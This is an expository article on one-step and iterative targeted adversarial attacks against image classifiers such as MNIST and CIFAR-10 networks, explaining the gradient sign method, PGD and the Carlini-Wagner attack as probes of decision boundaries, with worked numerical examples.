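# One-Step and Iterative Targeted Adversarial Attacks as Probes of Classifier Decision Boundaries

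## Classifiers, decision boundaries and targeted adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as 0 for a handwritten 7. One-step attacks compute the whole alteration from a single gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Iterative attacks take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each. Researchers use both kinds to study classifiers as well as to defeat them. Each successful alteration moves an image across a decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes, so the alteration's size and direction are evidence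 of where that boundary lies.

### From pixels to labels

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 for blank background to 255 for full ink, so reading the pixels row by row gives a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Attack papers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the smallest change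 an ordinary image file can store is 1/255, or about 0.004.

With only ten classes, an experimenter can try every target class for every image. This is much harder on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes and typically requires a network to process more than 268,000 numbers per picture.

The network passes the vector through successive layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

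pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 4, 2 and 1 to three classes. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the classifier returns the first label. *IPGuard* (2019), a paper on recognising copied networks by their boundaries, explains that the largest logit always yields the largest probability. Either set of numbers therefore determines the label. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

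Cross-entropy loss measures how far the network is from putting all its probability on a given class. It is minus the natural logarithm of that class's probability, which in the example is 0.17 for the first class, 2.17 for the second and 3.17 for the third. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss for the correct class. A targeted attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to lower the loss for the target class. That loss can fall a long way without the label changing. If the second class rises to a probability of 0.3 while the first still holds 0.6, the loss for the second drops from 2.17 to 1.20, but the classifier still returns the first.

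### What counts as a decision boundary

The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs at which the logits zᵢ and zⱼ are equal and no other logit is higher. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) write the same condition in terms of probabilities and stress that a tie below first place is not an active boundary. With logits of 4, 2 and 2, for example, the second and third classes tie, but a small change to the image still leaves the first class with the highest logit. The classifier's full decision boundary is the union of the boundaries between all pairs of classes.

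Each piece of the decision boundary is usually a surface, possibly curved, with one dimension fewer than the space of images. Two classes may not share a piece of boundary near a given image. For example, a particular 7 may lie close to the region that the classifier labels 9, and that region may lie between the 7 and the nearest image labelled 0. An alteration that targets 0 can then cross the boundary between 7 and 9 and stop before it reaches the region labelled 0.

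The gap between two logits is a poor guide to an image's distance from the decision boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the logit margin, which is the lead of one class's logit over its best rival, from the margin, which is the distance from an image to the boundary in image space. Multiplying every logit by 100 makes the logit margin 100 times larger but leaves the distance unchanged. Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a training method that for a time seemed to protect against attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of a network's logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Yet the average Euclidean size of the change their attack made to get an MNIST digit classified as a randomly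 chosen other digit rose only from 1.76 to 2.2.

### Measuring the change to an image

Distance in the space of images depends on the norm, the rule that reduces a list of pixel changes to one number. Three are in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed at all.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value, whatever happens to the rest.

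If three pixels of a grey image change by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.2, the L0 norm of the change is 3, the L2 norm is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3, and the L-infinity norm is 0.2. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L0 norm of 784, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1. The second change is larger in L0 and L2 but smaller in L-infinity, so a distortion quoted without its norm means little. In a colour image each pixel has three values, and Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once in L0 however many of its values change. They do not call any of the three norms a perfect measure of what people notice.

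Attackers who restrict the size of a perturbation to a limit, usually written epsilon, mostly measure that size in the L-infinity norm. An epsilon of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 in either direction at the same time.

### The attacker's aim and knowledge

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the label the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, uses the same distinction and also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the model's outputs. A black-box attacker can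 get round that limit by transfer, which means making the adversarial example on a different model, to which they have white-box access, and then submitting it to the model under attack. A white-box attack probes the boundaries of the model that supplied the gradients, while a transferred attack tests whether a second model's boundaries lie in similar places.

A targeted experiment also needs a rule for choosing the target, and the rule has a large effect on the result. Carlini and Wagner used three. They drew the target at random from the incorrect classes, or they attacked every incorrect class and reported the easiest one, or they did the same and reported the hardest. (On ImageNet, where trying all 999 is costly, the class that the model considers least probable often stands in for the hardest.) Their figures for the one-step attack, in which they tried many step lengths and accepted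 any that reached the target, show how much hangs on the rule:

| Data | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |

The same method on the same networks can therefore look nearly infallible or nearly useless, depending on the target rule. Part of this spread is arithmetic. An image counts as a success under the easiest-target rule if the attack reaches at least one of nine classes, but under the hardest-target rule only if it reaches all nine. Suppose each attempt on MNIST had a 42% chance of success, independently of the others. At least one of the nine would then succeed for about 99% of images, and all nine for fewer than one image in a thousand. Attempts on the same image are surely not independent, so this is only a rough check. Still, it shows that the fall from 100% to 0% is weak evidence that some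 classes lie much farther away than others. The distortion each target requires is better evidence of that.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests on ImageNet, the one-step attack caused the classifier to mislabel every image and produced a randomly chosen target label for 2% of them. It never succeeded when the target was the least probable class.

### Errors and hits

The ImageNet result depends on a distinction that summaries of attacks often blur. The error rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong in any way. The target hit rate is the share that it assigns to the target class. Consider two invented attacks on the same 100 images, all of which the model classified correctly beforehand:

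| | Still correct | Target class | Another wrong class | Error rate | Target hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 8 | 2 | 90 | 92% | 2% |
| Attack B | 38 | 60 | 2 | 62% | 60% |

Attack A lowers the model's accuracy more than Attack B does, but it almost completely fails as a targeted attack. It shows that 92 of the images lie within reach of some decision boundary, but provides only two data points about the target class's region. Attack B causes fewer errors but shows that the target region is within reach of 60 images.

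The error rate also does not start from zero. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network classified about 80% of unaltered test images correctly, so an untargeted attack on the full test set would start with an error rate of about 20%. Experimenters often test only on images that the model classifies correctly, as Carlini and Wagner did on ImageNet. The source class, which is the class the model assigns to the unaltered image, is then also the correct class.

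### How often, and how far

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, divides attacks into two kinds. Fixed-budget attacks search for the input that causes the greatest error within a set distortion budget, and papers report how often they succeed. Minimum-distance attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and papers report the mean or median size of that change. Cinà and colleagues object that these figures are not directly comparable.

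An attack's success rate at a given distortion budget and its median distortion can both be read from a curve of success rate against budget. If an attack on five images succeeds at distortions of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.31, its success rate is 40% at a budget of 0.10 and 80% at a budget of 0.25, and its median distortion is 0.12. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for publishing the whole curve, because two models' curves can cross, and a single budget then gives a misleading ranking. When they varied the L2 budget in the ranking of CIFAR-10 defences by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, 17 defences moved by five places or more.

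Neither question has an exact answer, because attacks are searches that can miss adversarial examples. As Scionis and colleagues note, the distortion an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest one that exists. A success at 0.12 proves that the target region comes within 0.12 of the image, but a failure at 0.12 doesn't rule this out, since a better search might have succeeded. Failures are therefore a weak guide to the boundary when the attack is one-step, because it searches so little.

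The choice of target also affects distances. An input must leave its source class to reach any target class, so the smallest targeted distortion is never less than the smallest untargeted one. Scionis and colleagues use targets only to steer the search and accept any wrong label. Their curves therefore measure the distance to the nearest wrong class, which may not be the target.

### From the first targeted attack to the fast gradient sign method

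Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 two groups demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct such inputs systematically. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently did the same for deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they coined the term "adversarial examples".

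The attack that Szegedy and colleagues devised was targeted from the start. Given an image x and a target class, they looked for the image x′ closest to x in L2 that the network would assign to the target, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. Nobody can easily solve that problem as it stands, because the label is an all-or-nothing condition with no slope to follow. They replaced it with a smooth one, minimising

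c · ‖x′ − x‖² + loss(x′, target),

where the constant c sets the price of distance against progress towards the target. They solved this for one value of c after another, using an optimiser called L-BFGS that needs many gradients per run, and searched for the value that gave the closest successful image. In today's terms the method was both an iterative targeted attack and a minimum-distance attack. It worked reliably, and the resulting images often fooled other networks with different architectures or training data. It was also slow, too slow to generate fresh adversarial examples throughout a network's training.

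One-step attacks came second, as a shortcut. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks behave almost linearly around an image, so hundreds of tiny pixel changes in the right directions add up to a large change in the output. If so, one gradient should be enough to find an adversarial example. The paper's fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss for the correct class. The targeted version instead lowers the loss for a chosen class.

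With an L-infinity budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the method produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier without hidden layers and 89.4% in a deeper network. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that people could still read the altered digits without difficulty, since nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. On CIFAR-10, they reported an error rate of 87.15% at a budget of 0.1. They had rescaled those images, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the ordinary pixel range and cannot be compared directly with budgets in later work. These results are evidence that a single step, computed from one gradient, very often crosses some decision boundary. The attacks were untargeted, so the error rates do not measure how often one step would have reached a class the attacker had chosen in advance.

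## Theory: what one gradient step towards a target can and cannot reach

To turn the fast gradient sign method into a targeted attack, an attacker replaces the correct label with the target and reverses the direction of the step. Write x for the image, t for the target class and J(x, t) for the cross-entropy loss of the target. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes J(x + δ, t) as low as possible while no pixel value moves by more than ε. For a deep network this is a hard problem. The one-step attack swaps it for an easy one by treating the loss as a straight slope:

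J(x + δ, t) ≈ J(x, t) + g · δ, where g = ∇ₓJ(x, t).

The gradient g has one entry for each pixel value, and g · δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. No product depends on any other pixel, so the attacker can minimise them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = −ε, and where it is negative the best choice is +ε. Together these choices give the one-step targeted attack:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

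If the loss were exactly linear in the input, it would fall by ε‖g‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and no other change within the budget would lower it further. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them to this range still gives the best permitted change in the linear problem, but each clipped pixel lowers the loss by less than ε times its absolute gradient.

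*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives this formula for ImageNet networks and two ways to choose t, either the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability on the unaltered image or a class drawn at random. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) calls the same attack the targeted gradient sign method and often uses the next digit as the target, such as 8 for an image of a 7. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a single step of gradient descent on the target's loss inside an L-infinity box.

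With an L2 budget the best step in the linear problem is different. It follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

x′ = x − ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

Kurakin and colleagues list the untargeted form of this step among their one-step methods. Each pixel now moves in proportion to its gradient entry, and the predicted fall in the loss is ε‖g‖₂.

### What the gradient contains

The target's loss is −z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z stands for the logits. Differentiating it gives

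∇J(x, t) = Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ − ∇z_t,

the probability-weighted sum of all the logit gradients minus the gradient of the target's logit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the same identity for the correct class. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the downhill direction is also

−∇J(x, t) = Σ pⱼ(∇z_t − ∇zⱼ), summed over every class j except t.

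Each term is a direction that raises the target's logit relative to that of one other class, and its weight is that class's current probability. In the classifier with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the second class is the target, the term for the source class has a weight of 0.844 and the term for the third class has a weight of 0.042. If every logit were ten times larger, the weight on the third class would fall to about one part in ten trillion.

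For a confident network, the downhill direction is very nearly ∇z_t − ∇z_s, where s is the source class. The target logit gains on the source logit fastest in this direction, which is perpendicular to the surface where the two tie if the logits are linear. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network of two linear layers, the best L2 change for raising one logit relative to another follows the normal to the boundary between those two classes. The sign step uses only the signs of the components of ∇z_t − ∇z_s. In either norm, the logits of the other classes have almost no influence on the step's direction.

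The untargeted attack climbs the loss of the source class instead. The same algebra gives its direction as

∇J(x, s) = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_s), summed over every class i except s.

In the untargeted gradient, every weight is the probability of a wrong class. As the probability of the source class, p_s, approaches 1, all these weights shrink towards zero and the gradient vanishes. The targeted gradient does not vanish, because its largest term has the weight p_s.

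The vanishing matters only because computers round. In exact arithmetic, even a tiny gradient would keep its sign. But 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁵ as zero, and a class's probability falls that low when its logit is a little over 100 below the largest. When this happens to every wrong class, the untargeted gradient is exactly zero and the attack returns the image unchanged. Ross saw this in networks trained with defensive distillation, which inflates logits. On MNIST, untargeted one-step attacks on these networks often left the digits unaltered, but the gradients for chosen targets did not vanish, and the networks proved as vulnerable as others.

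Croce and Hein found a similar failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence. An iterative untargeted attack with a budget of 0.031 was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged, alone made the attack far more successful. Zero gradients are therefore evidence about the scale of the logits, and a failed untargeted attack on such a network is weak evidence of how far away the boundary is.

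The targeted loss also has a flat region, where the target's probability is close to 1, but this lies past the boundary and so hardly affects a single step that starts in the source region. An attacker can avoid softmax altogether by minimising the logit difference z_s − z_t, which gives the step sign(∇z_t − ∇z_s) at any level of confidence. The two kinds of loss differ more in attacks that continue past the boundary. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found a limit on the logits that attacks using cross-entropy could produce, but no such limit for attacks using logits directly.

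### The linear estimate of distance

The same approximation yields an estimate of how far the target is. A change δ raises the target's logit relative to the source's by about δ · (∇z_t − ∇z_s). With no pixel value moving by more than ε, the largest possible gain is ε‖∇z_t − ∇z_s‖₁. The two logits tie when this gain equals the initial gap between them, so the estimated L-infinity distance is

(z_s − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_s‖₁.

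Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derived this formula for a family of norms to train networks whose boundaries lie farther from the data. For an L2 distance, the denominator is the L2 norm of the same vector. As an example for the L-infinity distance, suppose the gap is 8 and the two logit gradients differ by 0.1 per pixel value on average. An MNIST digit has 784 values, so the denominator is 78.4 and the estimated distance is about 0.10. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same gap and average difference would give 0.026.

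Rescaling the logits multiplies the gap and the denominator by the same factor, so the estimate stays the same even though the gap changes. The estimate also shows why the least probable class may not be the farthest. A class with a gap of 5 and a denominator of 20 is an estimated 0.25 away, while a class with a gap of 8 and a denominator of 40 is an estimated 0.20 away.

Elsayed and colleagues count every tie between the source and target classes as a boundary, even where a third class scores higher than both and the prediction does not change. Even for a perfectly linear classifier, the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance to the target region, because the target must score higher than every other class, including the source.

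### How a third class blocks the step

A classifier with three classes and two pixels is enough to show how badly this can go. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the two pixels, and ignore the limits on pixel values. The logits are:

- source: 2
- target: 3d₁ + d₂
- third class: 2d₁ + 4d₂

For the unaltered image the logits are 2, 0 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. Substituting these into the formula for the downhill direction gives roughly (2.47, 0.47). Both entries are positive, so the sign step is ε(1, 1), and the logits change with the budget as follows:

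| ε | Source | Target | Third class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | source |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | third class |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | third class |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | third class |
| 1.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | third class |

Along this line the target's logit is 4ε and the third class's is 6ε. The third class's logit is larger at every positive ε, so no budget makes the one-step targeted attack succeed. The same step would work as an untargeted attack, since it enters the third class's region at ε = 0.333 and never leaves it.

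The linear estimate of the distance to the target is 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. At that budget the target ties with the source, but the third class is ahead of both. The target leads the third class only if d₁ is more than three times d₂, so the best use of a budget ε is d₁ = ε and d₂ = ε/3, which gives the target a logit of 10ε/3. This reaches 2 at the true distance, ε = 0.6, where all three classes tie. Real successes are possible at slightly larger budgets, such as the change (0.7, 0.1), which gives logits of 2, 2.2 and 1.8. The one-step attack misses them because it also moves the second pixel by the full budget, and each unit of d₂ adds 1 to the target's logit but 4 to the third class's.

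All three logits in this example are linear functions of the pixels, so their linear approximations are exact and curvature in the logits cannot explain the failure. The attack fails because it minimises a loss whose gradient depends on the class probabilities at the starting point. The third class has a probability of only 0.107 there, so the steep rise of its logit along the chosen line has little effect on the gradient.

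The L2 step succeeds here. A step of length 0.65 along (2.47, 0.47) reaches about (0.64, 0.12), where the logits are 2, 2.04 and 1.76. It hardly moves the second pixel because it keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components, which the sign function discards. This success is more luck than a general advantage. If the third logit were 4d₁ + 2d₂, it would rise faster than the target's along both steps, and both attacks would fail at every length, even though the target region would begin at an L-infinity distance of 1.

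In a linear classifier, each logit changes at a constant rate along any fixed line, so the class with the highest rate leads once the step is large enough. A target that starts behind the source must rise faster than the source, and there must be a single step length at which it is ahead of every other class. With two classes, the target only has to overtake the source. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, where the sign step is the most damaging change within the budget. Such a classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after a step of 0.25. They note that with more classes, one change usually cannot align with all the class weights at once.

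They also tried a single step towards a chosen class, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. On CIFAR-10 this produced the intended label 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They warned that the rate might fall on data with more classes, because the step would be more likely to raise another class's score by accident, as in the three-class example.

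Work by Stevinson and colleagues on superposition suggests why such accidents should be common. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be perpendicular, and a push along one also changes the readings for others. ResNet-18, a widely used ImageNet network, computes 1,000 logits from a 512-dimensional representation, so some overlap is unavoidable. If an attack moves the representation along w_t − w_s, the difference between the target's and the source's weight vectors, the logit of another class k changes in proportion to w_k · (w_t − w_s). The logits of classes whose weights resemble the target's will therefore rise along with the target's logit.

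Stevinson and colleagues use this overlap to explain why adversarial examples exist, as does *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). In small synthetic networks, the changes found by an iterative attack had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted optimum, where 1 would mean an identical direction. They call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. Their experiments do not measure how often a targeted step lands in a third class, so the role of third classes in one-step failures remains an inference from the geometry.

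### Curvature and overshoot

Deep networks add a second source of failure because their logits do not change linearly along the attack's line. Suppose the target's lead over the source at step size ε is −2 + 10ε − 10ε², and no other class interferes. The initial slope is 10, so a linear estimate puts the boundary at ε = 0.2, but the lead there is still −0.4. The lead becomes positive at about ε = 0.28, peaks at ε = 0.5 and becomes negative again at about ε = 0.72. A step of 0.2 therefore falls short, a step of 0.5 succeeds and a step of 0.8 overshoots. If the lead started at −3 instead of −2, it would never become positive, and every step size would fail.

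A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search would never do worse with it. A one-step attack always uses the whole budget, so it can overshoot and succeed less often with a larger one. Consistent with this, Kurakin and colleagues found that an ImageNet network classified 27.2% of images correctly after a one-step least-likely-class attack with a budget of 8 out of 255, and 29.5% with a budget of 16.

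Trying several step lengths can fix overshoot, but no length will work if the line along the step direction misses the target region. Carlini and Wagner tried many lengths in their one-step attack, so its many misses on random targets must come mostly from the direction of the step.

The size of the error depends on how much the logits depart from their tangents. A proof in *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps track of this departure. Let R_t and R_s be the amounts by which the target's and source's logits differ from their linear predictions at the crossing point, and let r be the rate at which the target initially gains on the source along the line. The crossing then lies at

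ε = (z_s − z_t − (R_t − R_s)) / r.

The boundary is nearer than the linear estimate if curvature raises the target's score relative to the source's (R_t − R_s > 0), and farther away if curvature lowers it. It usually seems to be farther away. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that the first-order estimate fell well short of the real distance except within about 0.01 of the boundary. Following the first-order direction until the label changed gave a much better estimate, which suggests that the gradient indicates the direction to the boundary more reliably than the distance.

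*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error of an L2 gradient step using only the gradient. Suppose a step would change the output by η if the function were linear. The actual change then differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's reach. For example, if the gradient changes by no more than 10%, a step meant to change the output by 5 will change it by between 4.5 and 5.5. A small change in the gradient therefore guarantees that the step is accurate, but a large change doesn't mean the step will fail, because the gradient can change a great deal in directions that have no effect on the step.

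### The linearity argument and its critics

Whether curvature is a serious obstacle depends on how linear networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to near-linearity. They started from a single unit that computes the weighted sum w · x of n pixel values. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. The effect on the sum therefore grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With n = 784, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the sum changes by 7.84.

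They extended the argument to deep networks by pointing out that designers choose nearly linear components because these are easier to train. As evidence, they varied the step length for one MNIST digit and found that the logits followed a few nearly straight segments and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of lengths. By contrast, radial basis function networks respond only to inputs close to stored templates and are far from linear. At a budget of 0.25, the sign method caused one such network to misclassify 55.4% of MNIST inputs, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%.

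Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the argument from dimension. They argued that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the sum w · x for the unattacked image also grows in proportion to n, so the relative effect of the attack stays constant. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. To make the classifier get 99% of the digits wrong, the attack needed an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both are about 0.16, so having about fifty times as many pixels made the classifier hardly any easier to fool.

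They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples, so linearity alone is evidently not enough to cause them. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, so moving an image to the boundary meant turning its right half grey, which a person would also judge to be halfway between the classes.

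The two sides are describing different cases when they discuss the effect of dimension. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels repeat one another, so their contributions to w · x add up. In the random networks that Bubeck and colleagues analyse, the contributions mostly cancel, so the output stays near 1 as the number of inputs d grows. Reversing the output's sign takes a change of length about 1, while the image has length √d. The relative size of the attack therefore shrinks as 1/√d, much as Goodfellow and colleagues expected. The gradient is almost constant over distances much smaller than √d, so one step reverses the sign with high probability. This proves that near-linearity can make one step sufficient, but the proof covers only untrained two-layer networks with a single output, where there is no third class for the step to reach.

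Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that training images occupy only a thin part of the space of images. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part but still be tilted so that it passes very close to the images in directions where the data hardly vary. This explanation concerns the boundary's angle rather than its shape. It is compatible with an effective one-step attack because a flat but tilted boundary is both close and easy to reach in a straight line.

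Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) challenge the linear account more directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a method that divides a straight line through image space into the exact segments on which a network is linear, and applied it to the line between an image and its untargeted one-step adversarial example. The line crossed many segments, whereas it would stay within one if the strict linear account were right. For normally trained networks, it typically crossed more segments than a line of the same length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of tests. Crossing many segments would matter little if their slopes were nearly the same, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%.

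That result is strong evidence that the tangent plane does not accurately describe the region an attack crosses, but it is weaker evidence against the attack itself. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose lines on which the one-step attack had succeeded, so the gradient at the image was good enough to change the label even where it poorly described the gradients farther along. Using the same gradient for a targeted step is harder, because the step has to end in the target class's region.

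They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer linear segments for the same change in the input, so these networks were closer to linear around the images. This finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which had led Goodfellow and colleagues to expect resistance to come from more nonlinear models. Linearity makes a boundary easier to locate with one gradient, but it does not by itself place the boundary close to the image.

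## How iterative attacks correct the first step

A one-step attack never checks where its step has landed. An iterative attack moves a short way, computes a new gradient there and changes direction if the slope has changed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the simplest targeted attack of this kind, the iterative least-likely-class method. It has four steps:

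1. Choose as the target t the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the unaltered image x, and set x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's loss at the current image xₙ, and move every pixel value by a small amount α against the gradient's sign.
3. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

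In one line,

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, t))).

The method lowers the target class's cross-entropy loss as far as it can within the budget, without trying to keep the change smaller. Raising the loss of the correct class instead gives an untargeted attack, the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues preferred to target the least likely class on ImageNet because untargeted attacks there can produce uninteresting errors between similar classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Siberian husky mistaken for an Alaskan malamute, an error that is easy to cause and does little harm.

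### Why the second pixel turns back

In the three-class example, the one-step attack failed at every budget because it raised the third class's logit faster than the target's. An iterative attack that takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the gradient at each step reaches the target class. The source class's logit stays at 2 throughout.

| Step | Change (d₁, d₂) | Target logit | Third-class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
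| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | (0.7, −0.1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | (0.8, −0.2) | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The downhill direction at any point is p_s(3, 1) + p₃(1, −3), where p_s and p₃ are the current probabilities of the source and the third class. Its first component is always positive, so the first pixel keeps rising. The second component is p_s − 3p₃, which becomes negative once the third class's probability exceeds a third of the source's. At the start the probabilities are 0.787 and 0.107, so the second pixel rises. After two steps they are 0.571 and 0.257, so the second pixel falls, which lowers the third class's logit. By the fourth step the third class has lost enough probability for the second pixel to rise again, but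 only for one step.

The logits in this example are linear, so their gradients are the same everywhere, and recomputing the attack's gradient corrects only the weights given to the rival classes. In a deep network the logit gradients change too, so recomputing also corrects for curvature, and this correction can be large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports some successful changes whose inner product with the gradient at the unaltered image was negative, which means they pointed, on balance, away from the direction in which a one-step attack would have moved. The correlation with that first gradient also weakened as the changes grew larger.

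Mądry and colleagues popularised a variant called projected gradient descent, or PGD, which begins at a random point inside the budget. Its targeted form is

x₀ = x + u, xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, t))),

where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and ε, and Π replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an L-infinity budget, Π is the same clipping as before. The random start lets an attacker run the search several times, end in different places and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues mostly used the untargeted form, but they also tested a targeted one. Both forms work within a fixed budget.

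### Searching for the smallest change

The path in the table ends at a distortion of 0.8, although the target region begins at 0.6. An experimenter who wants to measure the distance to the boundary needs an attack that treats distance as something to minimise. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner does this for a chosen target:

1. Write each pixel value of the altered image as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and search over w instead of x′. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 without any clipping.
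2. For a given constant c, use the optimiser Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, to minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′).
3. If the result reaches the target, try a smaller c, and if it doesn't, try a larger one. Narrow the range by binary search and keep the closest success.

The function f is the logit margin, the lead of the strongest rival over the target:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ).

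The constant κ sets how far ahead the target has to be before f stops falling. Carlini and Wagner usually set it to 0, so moving past the boundary doesn't lower f any further. A larger κ produces images that the network classifies as the target with higher confidence.

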